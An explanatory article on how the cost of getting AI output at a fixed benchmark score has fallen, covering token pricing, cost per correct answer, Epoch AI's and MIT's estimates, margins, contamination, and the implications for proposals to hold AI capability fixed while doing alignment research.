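# Falling inference cost at a fixed capability level

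## Capability, price and cost: the basic terms

Falling inference cost at a fixed capability level is the decline over time in what it costs to get work of a given standard from an artificial intelligence model. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Training is the earlier process of adjusting the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training a model is largely a one-time expense, whereas inference costs something every time anyone uses the model. For a given standard of output, the cost of inference has been shrinking several-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI, put the rate at 13-fold a year in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Other researchers arrive at much lower figures, partly because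 they disagree about what to count.

### Tokens and the bill

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb, which the investment firm BOND credits to the AI company OpenAI, is that 100 tokens make about 75 words. Companies that sell access to models quote prices per million tokens, with one price for input (the text a customer sends) and a higher one for output (the text the model generates). Output is priced higher because each token takes more hardware time. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, because they already exist. It has to generate output one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it, and at every step the chips must read the model's parameters from memory again.

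The bill for one question is then simple arithmetic, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, set it out:

price of a question = (input price × input tokens) + (output price × output tokens)

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. By March 2026 it charged $1.75 and $14 for GPT-5.2, a far stronger model.

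Reasoning models generate a lot of intermediate text, called thinking tokens or reasoning tokens, before they give an answer. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on software that picks a model for each request, points out that providers bill these tokens at the output rate but leave them out of the response. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) broke down the bills of reasoning models across a range of benchmarks and found that thinking accounted for a median of 94.7% of the money spent on generated tokens. A price list gives the rate per token but not the number of tokens, so it doesn't show how much thinking will add to the bill.

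### A fixed score and frozen weights

To compare prices for the same performance, researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, and treat a particular score as a capability level. One of the levels that Roodman and Bye followed is 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI's o3 could reach it in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached the same score for a tiny fraction of the price. The comparison can include any model from any company, as long as it reaches that score.

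Freezing the weights is a stricter condition than fixing the score. The model itself cannot change, so it can become cheaper to use only through better chips, better software for running it, or a lower profit margin for the seller. When only the score is fixed, the price can also fall because someone trains a new, smaller model that reaches the same score. Starting from the same model on the same day, the price of a fixed score must therefore fall at least as fast as the price of frozen weights, and it will usually fall faster.

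A weakness of the looser condition is that two models with equal marks on a science exam may differ widely at everything else, and a developer can train a small model to do well on a test without making it good at the work the test is meant to represent. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. This matters more to someone who wants to replace an expensive AI researcher with a cheap one of the "same" capability than to someone who only wants exam questions answered.

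A model's score also depends on its settings. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes how reasoning models become more accurate on many tasks the longer they run. The same set of weights can therefore have several capability levels, each with its own price.

### Per token, per question, per correct answer

People often compare models by their list price per token. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen et al., 2026) tested whether the model with the lower list price also costs less to run. It compared the total cost of every pair of eight reasoning models on each of nine sets of tasks, from competition mathematics to open-ended chat. In 55 of the 252 comparisons, or 21.8%, the model with the lower list price cost more. In a revised version of the paper, with twelve sets of tasks, the share was 32%.

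One question from AIME, an American mathematics competition, shows how this happens. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both solved it in much the same way, but GPT-5.2 generated 1,023 tokens, including thinking, while Gemini 3 Flash generated 12,335. GPT-5.2's answer cost about 1.4 cents at $14 per million tokens, and Gemini 3 Flash's cost about 3.7 cents at $3 per million. When Chen and colleagues excluded thinking tokens from the cost of every answer, 70% of the reversals disappeared, which is good evidence that thinking causes most of them.

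How far a price list misleads depends on the work, though. In *Switchcraft*, models handled requests that call on outside software tools, and their ranking by actual bill matched their ranking by list price for all but the two cheapest. The price of a question also varies between runs. Chen and colleagues found that the same model, given the same question repeatedly, used up to 9.7 times as many thinking tokens in one run as in another, so the price of a question is an average over attempts.

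Wrong answers cost money too, and they are not especially cheap. On problems that models rarely solved, token use in *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, stayed erratic and often large. A buyer who needs a correct answer has to pay for the failures along the way. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, put this into a formula:

v = C / R

*C* is the expected cost of one attempt at a problem, *R* is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and *v* is the cost-of-pass, the expected spending per correct answer. If attempts are independent, the average number needed for one success is 1/*R*, so *v* = *C*/*R*. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average. If a model never succeeds, *R* is zero and the cost-of-pass is infinite. Erol and colleagues compute *C* from token prices, so cost-of-pass is what the buyer pays, not what the provider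 spends, although the name could suggest otherwise.

Suppose two models attempt the same problem, and ignore the input tokens.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $2 | $10 |
| Output tokens per attempt | 15,000 | 4,000 |
| Price per attempt | 3 cents | 4 cents |
| Probability of success | 50% | 80% |
| Price per correct answer | 6 cents | 5 cents |

Model A's tokens are five times cheaper. Its attempts are still cheaper, but only by a quarter. Its correct answers cost 20% more.

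*R* has to be the success rate on a single problem. A model that scores 50% on a benchmark might have an even chance on every question, or it might always solve half the questions and never solve the rest. In the second case, no number of retries will help with the unsolved half, so dividing the average bill by 0.5 gives a meaningless figure. Erol and colleagues avoid this by calculating the cost-of-pass for each problem separately. Where hiring a human expert would be cheaper than using the model, they use the expert's estimated fee instead, which keeps every figure finite.

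On the 2024 AIME problems, this gave a cost of $14.67 per problem for GPT-4o mini, whose tokens cost under a dollar per million, and $2.03 for o3-mini, a reasoning model with more expensive tokens. Most of the difference is the cost of human labor that the weaker model could not replace. On two-digit addition, by contrast, the small model Llama-3.1-8B was about 400 times cheaper than OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

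The formula also leaves out the cost of recognizing a correct answer. This omission is harmless for a mathematics problem with a known solution, but not for open-ended work. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article argued that the price of finished work, including retries, checks and human sign-off, must be falling much more slowly than the price of a benchmark score. That seems likely, at least while people do the checking.

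### Price and cost

Price is what the buyer pays, and cost is what the provider spends on chips, power and operation to serve the model. The difference is the provider's margin, which can be negative. If a company spends $2 to generate a million tokens and cuts its price from $8 to $2 when a rival appears, the price falls fourfold but the cost stays the same.

Competition has lowered prices separately from any fall in costs. Reasoning models at first carried a steep premium per token over ordinary ones. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices in the AI market, reports that the premium fell from 83 times to 0.51 times within two quarters after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose parameters anyone can download. Some of that drop may have reflected real efficiency, since R1 was a new model with its own costs, but it is hard to believe that all of it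 did. Roodman and Bye suggest more generally that the first company to reach a new performance level can charge extra briefly, until others catch up.

Subsidies can also make prices fall faster than costs. Another commenter on their article objected that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, and that the curve would look flatter with the losses added back. This is true only if the subsidy grows as a share of cost. If a seller always charges 80% of cost, price and cost fall at the same rate.

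Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If that continues, scarcity could allow providers to maintain or raise their prices while their costs keep falling.

### Converting between rates

Studies report the same kind of decline in different units. The annual reduction factor, *F*, is how many times cheaper a given performance is after one year. The others follow from it:

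- percentage fall in a year = 1 − 1/*F*
- log points = 100 × ln *F*, where ln is the natural logarithm
- halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *F*

The annual factor comes from compounding the share of the price that remains each quarter. If the price falls 47% a quarter, 53% of it remains after one quarter and 0.53⁴, or about 7.9%, remains after four. Dividing 1 by 0.079 gives 12.7, which rounds to the 13-fold figure.

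| Annual reduction factor | Fall per year | Fall per quarter | Log points per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 10% | 41 | 20.5 months |
| 2 | 50% | 16% | 69 | 12 months |
| 3 | 67% | 24% | 110 | 7.6 months |
| 5 | 80% | 33% | 161 | 5.2 months |
| 10 | 90% | 44% | 230 | 3.6 months |
| 13 | 92% | 47% | 256 | 3.2 months |
| 100 | 99% | 68% | 461 | 1.8 months |

Percentages are hard to compare when prices fall this fast. Falls of 90% and 99% look similar, but a buyer pays ten times less after the larger one. Log points add up, so one can split a decline among its causes. Suppose a price falls 13-fold a year for three years, about 770 log points in total, while the seller goes from charging ten times its cost to charging half its cost. The change in margin accounts for a factor of 20, or 300 log points. The remaining 470 come from a fall in cost of 157 log points a year,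 or a factor of 4.8. Margins cannot keep changing this much indefinitely, but over a few years they can make a large difference to the measured rate.

### From cheaper inference to more labor

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself over many steps. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count one continuously running session of a model as one agent, and an agent-hour is an hour of such a session. How much labor AI can supply then comes down to one identity:

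agent-hours = available computing power ÷ computing power needed per agent-hour

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 processors and each can run ten agents at once. An agent-hour then takes a tenth of a processor-hour, so the laboratory's 24,000 processor-hours a day supply 240,000 agent-hours. If better software halves the processor time needed per agent-hour, the same processors supply 480,000. Gains in computing power and efficiency multiply, so three times the computing power and a fifth of the processor time per agent-hour would give fifteen times the labor. Agents also run through nights and weekends, so one agent works as many hours as about 4.2 people on a 40-hour week.

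A laboratory that runs its own models pays the cost and not the price, so a price cut that only reduces a seller's profit margin adds no agent-hours. Available computing power also depends on more than arithmetic speed. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Finally, the identity measures hours rather than results, so it leaves out the gain when a model needs fewer tokens to finish a job and gets more done in each agent-hour.

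The identity matters most to people who propose a capability hold, a policy of not advancing AI beyond a set capability level for some time. They want to stop because safety research needs time. Joe Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that developers who lack the time at each stage to make the next stage safe will fail, and that AI systems that do alignment research (research on making AI act as people intend) would help a lot. A stronger model would do that research better, but it would also be more dangerous. More copies of a model that people already know how to control would add research without that danger, although somebody would have to supervise them all.

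The most detailed proposal of this sort is Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The United States and China would stop advancing AI in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human minds, keep it in guarded data centers, and spend about ten years using it to solve alignment. Alexander puts this work at tens of billions of researcher-years. In a summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

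Whether that much labor would be available depends on how far both terms of the identity can change while capability stays fixed. Cheaper computing also makes such a plan harder to maintain. Astral Codex Ten lists the steady improvement of chips and algorithms among the reasons a hold on capability cannot last, because once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors cannot find every machine that might be training one.

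## Epoch AI's measurements of the cheapest way to reach a benchmark score

Epoch AI has twice measured how quickly the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls. Its March 2025 study compared list prices per token and found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Its September 2026 study compared the cost of answering a question and found an average decline of 13-fold a year. The older study is now mainly of historical interest, but its data show how much the measured rate depends on which score and models are chosen.

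### Price per token: the March 2025 study

Adamczewski (2025), in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, covered six benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; GPQA Diamond; two sets of mathematics problems; HumanEval, which consists of short programming tasks; and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The capability levels were the scores of well-known models. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, for instance, so 33% became one of the levels. Epoch AI then picked out each later model that scored at least as well and undercut all its predecessors on price:

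| Release | Cheapest model with at least 33% | Price per million tokens | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

These prices are averages that count three input tokens for every output token, which is how GPT-4's $30 and $60 become $37.50.

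Epoch AI estimated the rate of decline by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the price over time. For the models in the table, the line falls from $53 in March 2023 to about 8 cents in December 2024, or 40-fold per year. This rate, for matching GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions, became the study's best-known example. The actual first and last prices, $37.50 and 12 cents, give a fall of about 27-fold per year. The line doesn't fit very well because the price moved in jumps. It fell 12-fold in the week between the releases of Mistral Large and Claude 3 Haiku, and hardly moved in the last seven months of the period.

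The 33% score in this example is also very low, since GPQA questions have four options and random guessing gets about 25%. A fall in the price of reaching 33% is therefore weak evidence that models good at science have become cheaper.

The slowest decline, about 9-fold a year, was for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU. The fastest, about 900-fold a year, was for GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond. The 900-fold figure is extrapolated from seven months of prices. The cheapest model at that level cost $7.50 in May 2024 and 12 cents in December, a fall of about 60-fold, and the annual rate assumes that the same pace would have continued for another five months. The rate also depends heavily on one model, Microsoft's small Phi 4, which scored exactly 53%. Phi 4 doesn't reach another level in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 56%. At that level, the fitted prices imply a decline of about 250-fold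 a year, less than a third of the rate at 53%.

Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines had all occurred within the previous year, so it was less clear that they would persist.

*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), a post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had earlier used much the same approach, tracking the price of the cheapest model that scored at least 42% on MMLU. In November 2021 that was GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later it was Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, at 6 cents. The price had fallen 1,000-fold, or 10-fold a year. For a score of at least 83%, it had fallen 62-fold since March 2023, a slightly faster rate. Appenzeller searched only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and so may have missed cheaper ones. The firm invests in AI companies and has reasons to favor a steep decline, but its figure is near the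 bottom of Epoch AI's range.

### Cost per question: the September 2026 report

Token prices can mislead when some models think far longer than others. Epoch AI checked this for its first study and found, as quoted by the blog Simian Words, that the cost of running an evaluation had declined at a similar rate to the price per token. The check used six trends, and most of the models were from before reasoning became common. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) avoids the problem by measuring a model's cost per benchmark question, including the cost of thinking.

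The report covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, with data from 2023 onward. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fixes a score and finds the lowest cost of reaching it with the models on sale at successive dates. This cost falls only when a new model reaches the score for less than every earlier one, and it stays the same between such releases.

Averaged over scores and benchmarks, the cost fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye report that it fell more slowly for games, at 39–43% a quarter (7- to 10-fold a year), and faster for mathematics, at 50–52% (16- to 19-fold). After two years, those rates would make a game puzzle 50 to 100 times cheaper and a mathematics problem 250 to 360 times cheaper. The cost may have fallen faster for mathematics because it attracted more of the work on efficiency. Developers have put a lot of effort into training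 models on problems with checkable answers, and few customers pay for chess puzzles. This is a guess about incentives, and a handful of benchmarks can't confirm it.

The averages also hide how unevenly costs fall. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), a news article on the report, describes costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as nearly unchanged between 2025 and 2026 until they dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. A buyer who had budgeted for a steady 13-fold fall would have paid more than planned for a year and then less.

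Roodman and Bye extend the same pace back to November 2021, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to everyone, but they call the evidence for those earlier years coarser. The claim that AI has been getting 13 times cheaper for five years therefore rests on measurements for only about three of those years.

### From 30 cents to a twenty-fifth of a cent

Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. They estimate that an OpenAI model released on 31 January 2025 could reach it for an average of $0.30 a question. GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released just under 18 months later, did so for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall based on unrounded figures.

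It isn't clear which model the first one was. Roodman and Bye call it o3, but the date matches o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025. The full o3 came out in April. The cost fits o3 better. At o3-mini's launch price of $4.40 per million output tokens, 30 cents would buy about 68,000 tokens, which is implausibly many for an average multiple-choice question. At o3's launch price of $40, it would buy 7,500. If the model was o3, the same fall took about 15 months rather than 18, and the annual rate is about 170-fold rather than 80-fold.

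Either way, the 725-fold drop is unusually steep. At a rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months, from 30 cents to about 0.6 cents. Luna cost about one-sixteenth of that. The report's main curve for GPQA Diamond uses a higher score, 81.25%, according to TechSpot.

The cheap model here is also closed-weight. Tabarrok (2026) sees this sort of decline in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* as a reason to think that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' own models are getting cheaper at every level of performance.

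### The slowdown with age

The cost of reaching a score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost initially falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, and that two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They describe the later pace as half as fast, which is right for the quarterly percentages. In log points, the decline slows from about 430 a year to 155, so the later pace is closer to a third of the initial one.

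Over two years, the cost would fall about 5,600-fold if it kept falling at its initial pace, but about 350-fold if the pace slowed steadily from the first rate to the second. Under a plan that froze capability for a decade, the cost would fall slowly for most of that time, and nobody has yet tracked a single score long enough to say where the cost levels out.

Roodman and Bye's possible explanation is an early premium that competition and better technology then erode. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* had similarly interpreted the earlier price declines as evidence of both a more competitive market and large gains in efficiency. If the premium matters, prices should fall more slowly where the premium was always small. Open-weight models offer a test of this, because any company can host them and undercut the others. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*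 finds much smaller price declines for models with open licenses, and less variation in those declines between levels of quality.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Open-weight models usually reach a given score some months after the best closed ones. By then, the fastest part of the decline may be over for all models, for reasons unrelated to profit.

One such reason is that the first model to reach a score may actually be expensive to run. It is often the company's largest model, and it may reach the score only by thinking for a very long time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, letting it think longer often seems more efficient than further reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the success or failure of its attempts. A developer can then reach a new score early at a high cost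 per question. Later models reach it with fewer parameters or shorter reasoning, so the cost drops quickly even if the seller never earned an unusual margin. A chart of prices would not show whether the early price was high because of the seller's margin or because the model was inefficient.

The end of the curve may have a more mundane cause. In the March 2025 data, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU. From July 2024 onward, the three models that successively became the cheapest way to match it scored far higher, at 71%, 64% and 75%, while the price fell only from 10 cents to 7 cents per million tokens. Somebody could presumably have built a worse and cheaper model, but hardly anyone wants to buy one as weak as GPT-3, so the price of an old score would then be the price of the smallest model that companies choose to sell.

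If much of the slowdown comes from companies losing interest in a capability level and moving on to the next, the cost could fall further than market prices suggest, because a laboratory that had to stay at one level would have reason to keep making it cheaper. If the slowdown comes mainly from running out of easy technical improvements, the laboratory would hit the same limit. Prices alone can't show how much each cause contributes, which matters a great deal for estimating how much labor a frozen level of capability could supply.

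### Electricity, computing, batteries and DNA

Roodman and Bye also find that the price of AI has fallen 4 times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing, 6 times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity.

"Times as fast" has a particular meaning here. TechSpot gives the fall in battery costs as about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, which works out at 14 log points a year. A 13-fold annual fall is 256 log points, and 256 divided by 14 is about 18. So the multiples compare rates in log points, or equivalently the time a price takes to halve. They don't mean that AI gets 18 times cheaper whenever batteries halve in price. Converted back from the multiples, the rates are approximately these:

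| Technology | Annual reduction factor | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 13 | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 1.9 | 13 months |
| Computing | 1.5 | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 1.15 | 5 years |
| Electricity | 1.05 | 15 years |

The ranking is probably right, since no plausible correction would make battery costs fall as fast as AI costs. The exact multiples are less reliable, partly because the series cover such different periods. The electricity series covers the century up to 1973, the computing series covers about 60 years up to 2001, and the AI series has about three years of proper data from the beginning of a new industry. Averages over many decades include long stretches of slow progress, which the AI series is too short to include. Because declines slow as a technology ages, it would be fairer to compare AI's first years with the first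 or fastest years of the other technologies.

The things compared also differ in kind. A kilowatt-hour did the same work in 1973 as in 1900, and a buyer could use it for anything that ran on electricity, whereas a score of 75% on a science exam is only a stand-in for what people buy from an AI company. Computing is also an ingredient of AI, so better chips lower the price of AI, and better software lowers it further. It would therefore be odd if AI got cheaper more slowly than computing alone. A like-for-like comparison would use the falling cost of a fixed computing job, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather to a given accuracy, with the best program and the best machine of each year.

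The comparison does show that past technologies are a poor guide to budgeting for AI. If the 13-fold rate holds, a company that expects AI costs to halve about every year and a half, as hardware costs do, will overestimate them by a factor of more than eight after one year.

### Choosing the cheapest model

Both studies take the lowest price at each date, which makes them sensitive to flukes. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a model whose true ability is 75% can easily score three points higher or lower by chance. With enough new cheap models, one will eventually pass the threshold by luck, and its price then counts from that day on. Phi 4's effect on the 900-fold figure shows how much a single borderline model can change the result over a short period. Such accidents should partly cancel out over three years and many score levels, which is a good reason to trust the 13-fold average more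 than any one example.

The cheapest model differs from test to test, so a buyer who wants a single model can't get all the low prices. In the March 2025 data, the cheapest model that matched GPT-4 was Phi 4 on science questions (12 cents per million tokens), Llama 3.1 8B on programming (10 cents), Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B in people's votes (7 cents) and Gemini 2.0 Flash on general knowledge (18 cents). Gemini 2.0 Flash also beat GPT-4 comfortably on science questions and in the votes. Someone who wanted one model for those three purposes would have paid 18 cents instead of 7 or 12, compared with $37.50 two years earlier. That difference is small compared with the fall in price, but it would be larger for a buyer who needed twenty abilities, including some that no benchmark covers.

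### Training on the test

Some of the fall may come from contamination, where developers trained cheap models on the benchmark's own questions, as Appenzeller admitted could happen with MMLU. The effect on a price series is hard to know, but it may not be small. In the first version of *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index of AI prices adjusted for quality. Leaving out benchmarks that showed signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of models but shifted the index by a factor of 1.6 a year. A few leaked questions can change the measured gaps between models without changing their order, and a price index depends on the size of those gaps.

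Unusual tasks are a partial check, because developers are less likely to have trained on anything similar. WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 odd machine-learning problems, in which a model writes code, gets feedback on how well it worked and tries again, up to five times. The costs are actual spending per task, so they include long answers and failed attempts. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about 60 cents a task. By the summer of 2025, Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, matched its score for about 0.14 cents a task. The cost fell more than 400-fold in two years, or about 20-fold a year.

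A regression over all score levels on WeirdML, from 5% to 55%, shows an even faster decline, with the cost halving about every two months, or falling 64-fold a year. The result depends on how the line is fitted. Treating all the scatter as error in the costs gives a halving time of 2.4 months (33-fold a year), while treating it all as error in the dates gives 1.7 months (about 150-fold). The regression also pools scores that models had reached long ago with scores they had only just reached, for which costs would have been falling fastest. The costs of old models come from runs in the summer of 2025, which could make early open-weight models look cheaper than they were, though few of those models affect the data before 2025.

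The same method gives a less precise estimate for Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises, because there is little more than a year of results. The estimated halving time ranges from one month to 2.4 months, which corresponds to costs falling roughly 3,200-fold to 30-fold per year.

So the cost on unfamiliar coding problems fell at least as fast as on well-known exams. If contamination explained most of the 13-fold rate, the cost on WeirdML should have fallen much more slowly than it did. This comparison can't rule out a smaller effect, because the two measurements cover different years and different work, and a 50% difference in the annual rate would not be detectable.

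CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a consultancy's blog post from August 2026, provides a rougher check using tasks closer to paid work. Its index combines nine evaluations, with about a third of the weight on tasks that take many steps. The cost of reaching one level of the index fell from $1.22 per task in February 2026 to 2.2 cents in August, a 56-fold drop in under six months. The post estimates a drop of between 30-fold and 100-fold over a full year, much less than that pace would imply, which again suggests that extrapolating from the steepest interval overstates the annual rate.

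### Prices below cost

Whether growing subsidies explain much of the fall depends on sellers' margins. The evidence is patchy, but much of it suggests that sellers were charging more than their running costs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* estimates the running cost of a model of a given size from the price charged by the cheapest company hosting one, on the reasoning that competition pushes prices toward cost. On that basis, many closed models sell at a substantial markup. According to the paper's discussion, DeepSeek, one of the cheapest sellers, reported a theoretical profit of 545% over cost on its inference. The calculation assumed that every customer paid the full price of the more expensive model, so the real profit was lower.

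Suppose OpenAI sold its first model at 6.5 times its running cost, which is DeepSeek's theoretical markup, and subsidized GPT-5.6 Luna by selling it at half its running cost. The change in margin would explain a factor of 13 in the 725-fold price fall, and the running cost would still have dropped about 56-fold in 18 months, or 15-fold a year. In this example, even an extreme swing from profit to loss leaves most of the decline, measured in log points, to real savings. The same swing would matter much more for an average score, where the price fell 47-fold over 18 months, because the running cost would then have fallen only about 2.4-fold a year. Prices can't show how often such swings happened, and even accurate cost data would combine the effects of cheaper chips and better models, which *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate.

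## MIT's estimate of how much of the fall is technical progress

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch, Matthias Mertens and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *The Price of Progress* in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They estimate that better algorithms alone cut the cost of reaching a given benchmark score by a factor of about three each year. Because AI companies rarely disclose their costs, the researchers worked from prices. They measured how fast the price of a score falls, then removed the parts they attributed to shrinking profit margins and cheaper chips. They counted the rest as algorithmic progress, which here covers everything from smaller models to better serving software.

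### Prices and token counts

The prices come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks what they cost. The group recovered past prices, from April 2024 to autumn 2025, from Internet Archive copies of the company's website. It took the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, including reasoning tokens, from Epoch AI's records. It then multiplied tokens by prices to get the cost of running the whole benchmark once.

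The study covers GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs. For each model, the group took the lowest price any host offered. If that price later fell, the group added the new price as another data point. It left out price increases, which it found usually happened because a cheap host had stopped offering an old model. This produced 138 data points from 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 from 19 models on SWE-bench.

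### The regression

The group then fitted this equation to each benchmark separately:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + ε

*Price* is the cost of running a particular model on the benchmark at a particular date. β₀ is a constant, and ε is the error, which is whatever the other terms don't explain about a model's price.

The logit of a score *Y* is ln(*Y*/(1 − *Y*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 75% has 1.1 and 90% has 2.2, so going from 75% to 90% counts as the same improvement as going from 50% to 75%. The group chose this scale because earlier work had found that benchmark scores on it rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. β₁ is the rise in log price associated with a one-unit rise in the logit.

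β₂ is the number the study is after. It is the yearly change in log price when the score stays the same, and the annual reduction factor is e raised to the power −β₂. On GPQA Diamond, β₂ is about −1.67, which gives a factor of 5.3.

Every model helps determine the trend, so one borderline model can't distort it as much as Phi 4 distorted Epoch AI's 900-fold figure. But the equation assumes that prices fall at the same rate for every score, which the study's data contradict.

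The main results use only models on the price-performance frontier, dropping any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both price and score. The table gives annual reduction factors, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Models included | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, all licenses | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) |
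| Frontier, open-weight only | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | too few models |
| Every model | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) |
| Every open-weight model | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) | 2.7 (1.4–5.2) | too few models |

A factor below 1 means prices rose. The SWE-bench estimate rests on 13 data points, and its interval runs from a yearly price increase of nearly half to a yearly 32-fold fall, so readers can conclude almost nothing from it about software engineering. The other intervals are also wide, and they should probably be wider, because the equation treats every data point as independent even though some are the same model at two different prices.

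### Taking out competition and hardware

To remove the effect of margins, the group looked only at open-weight models, whose hosts have to compete on price. If margins on these models are always thin, their prices can fall only as fast as the cost of running them. The gap between the open-weight trend and the trend for all models then measures the effect of competition on prices.

To remove the effect of better chips, the group divided the open-weight figure by the yearly gain in computing per dollar. It took the price of a fixed amount of computing to fall 30% a year, which means dividing by 1/0.7, or 1.43. The full calculation looks like this:

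| | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall per year | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Competition (total ÷ open-weight) | 5.3 ÷ 4.6 = 1.15 | 11.7 ÷ 4.7 = 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithms (open-weight ÷ hardware) | 4.6 ÷ 1.43 = 3.2 | 4.7 ÷ 1.43 = 3.3 |
| Shares of the fall, in log points | competition 9%, hardware 21%, algorithms 70% | competition 37%, hardware 15%, algorithms 48% |

The two benchmarks give similar estimates for algorithms but very different ones for competition. Algorithms account for most of the fall in cost on science questions but slightly less than half of it on mathematics.

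The two estimates are this close partly by luck, because both are uncertain. With the hardware adjustment, the interval for algorithms is 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 on mock AIME. The competition factor is even less certain, because it is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. If the two trends were statistically independent, which they aren't quite, its 90% interval would be about 0.4 to 3.4 for science and 0.8 to 8 for mathematics. Both intervals include 1, which would mean competition had no effect.

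The gap may also reflect faster technical progress on mathematics by companies with closed models during this period, not just competition. OpenAI sold reasoning models before good open-weight ones existed, and some of the later price cuts on closed reasoning models surely reflected smaller models and shorter thinking. The method counts any such progress as competition, which would make the estimate of 3.3 too low.

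### Whether open-weight prices follow costs

The estimate is distorted only if hosts' margins change over time. Suppose hosts charged 50% above cost at the start of the study and charged at cost 18 months later. Shrinking margins would then account for a factor of 1.3 a year, and the algorithmic factor on GPQA Diamond would drop from 3.2 to about 2.5.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds a break in the trend of token prices in May 2024, just after the MIT data begin, and links it to a price war that started when DeepSeek released V2 at $0.14 per million tokens. V2 was an open-weight model, so competition may have been reducing margins even among open-weight models, which are supposed to be free of this effect. The evidence for the break is 60 prices, only 16 of them from before it, so this is a weak reason to doubt that assumption.

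Costs can also fall without new algorithms if hosts use their servers more fully. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one small model on one type of chip, first answering requests one at a time and then many together. The chip cost per output token fell 126.7-fold. Commercial hosts were already combining requests in 2024, so their savings since then can't have been close to that large. But a host whose traffic grows can keep its chips busier and lower its prices, and the MIT method would count the lower prices as algorithmic progress.

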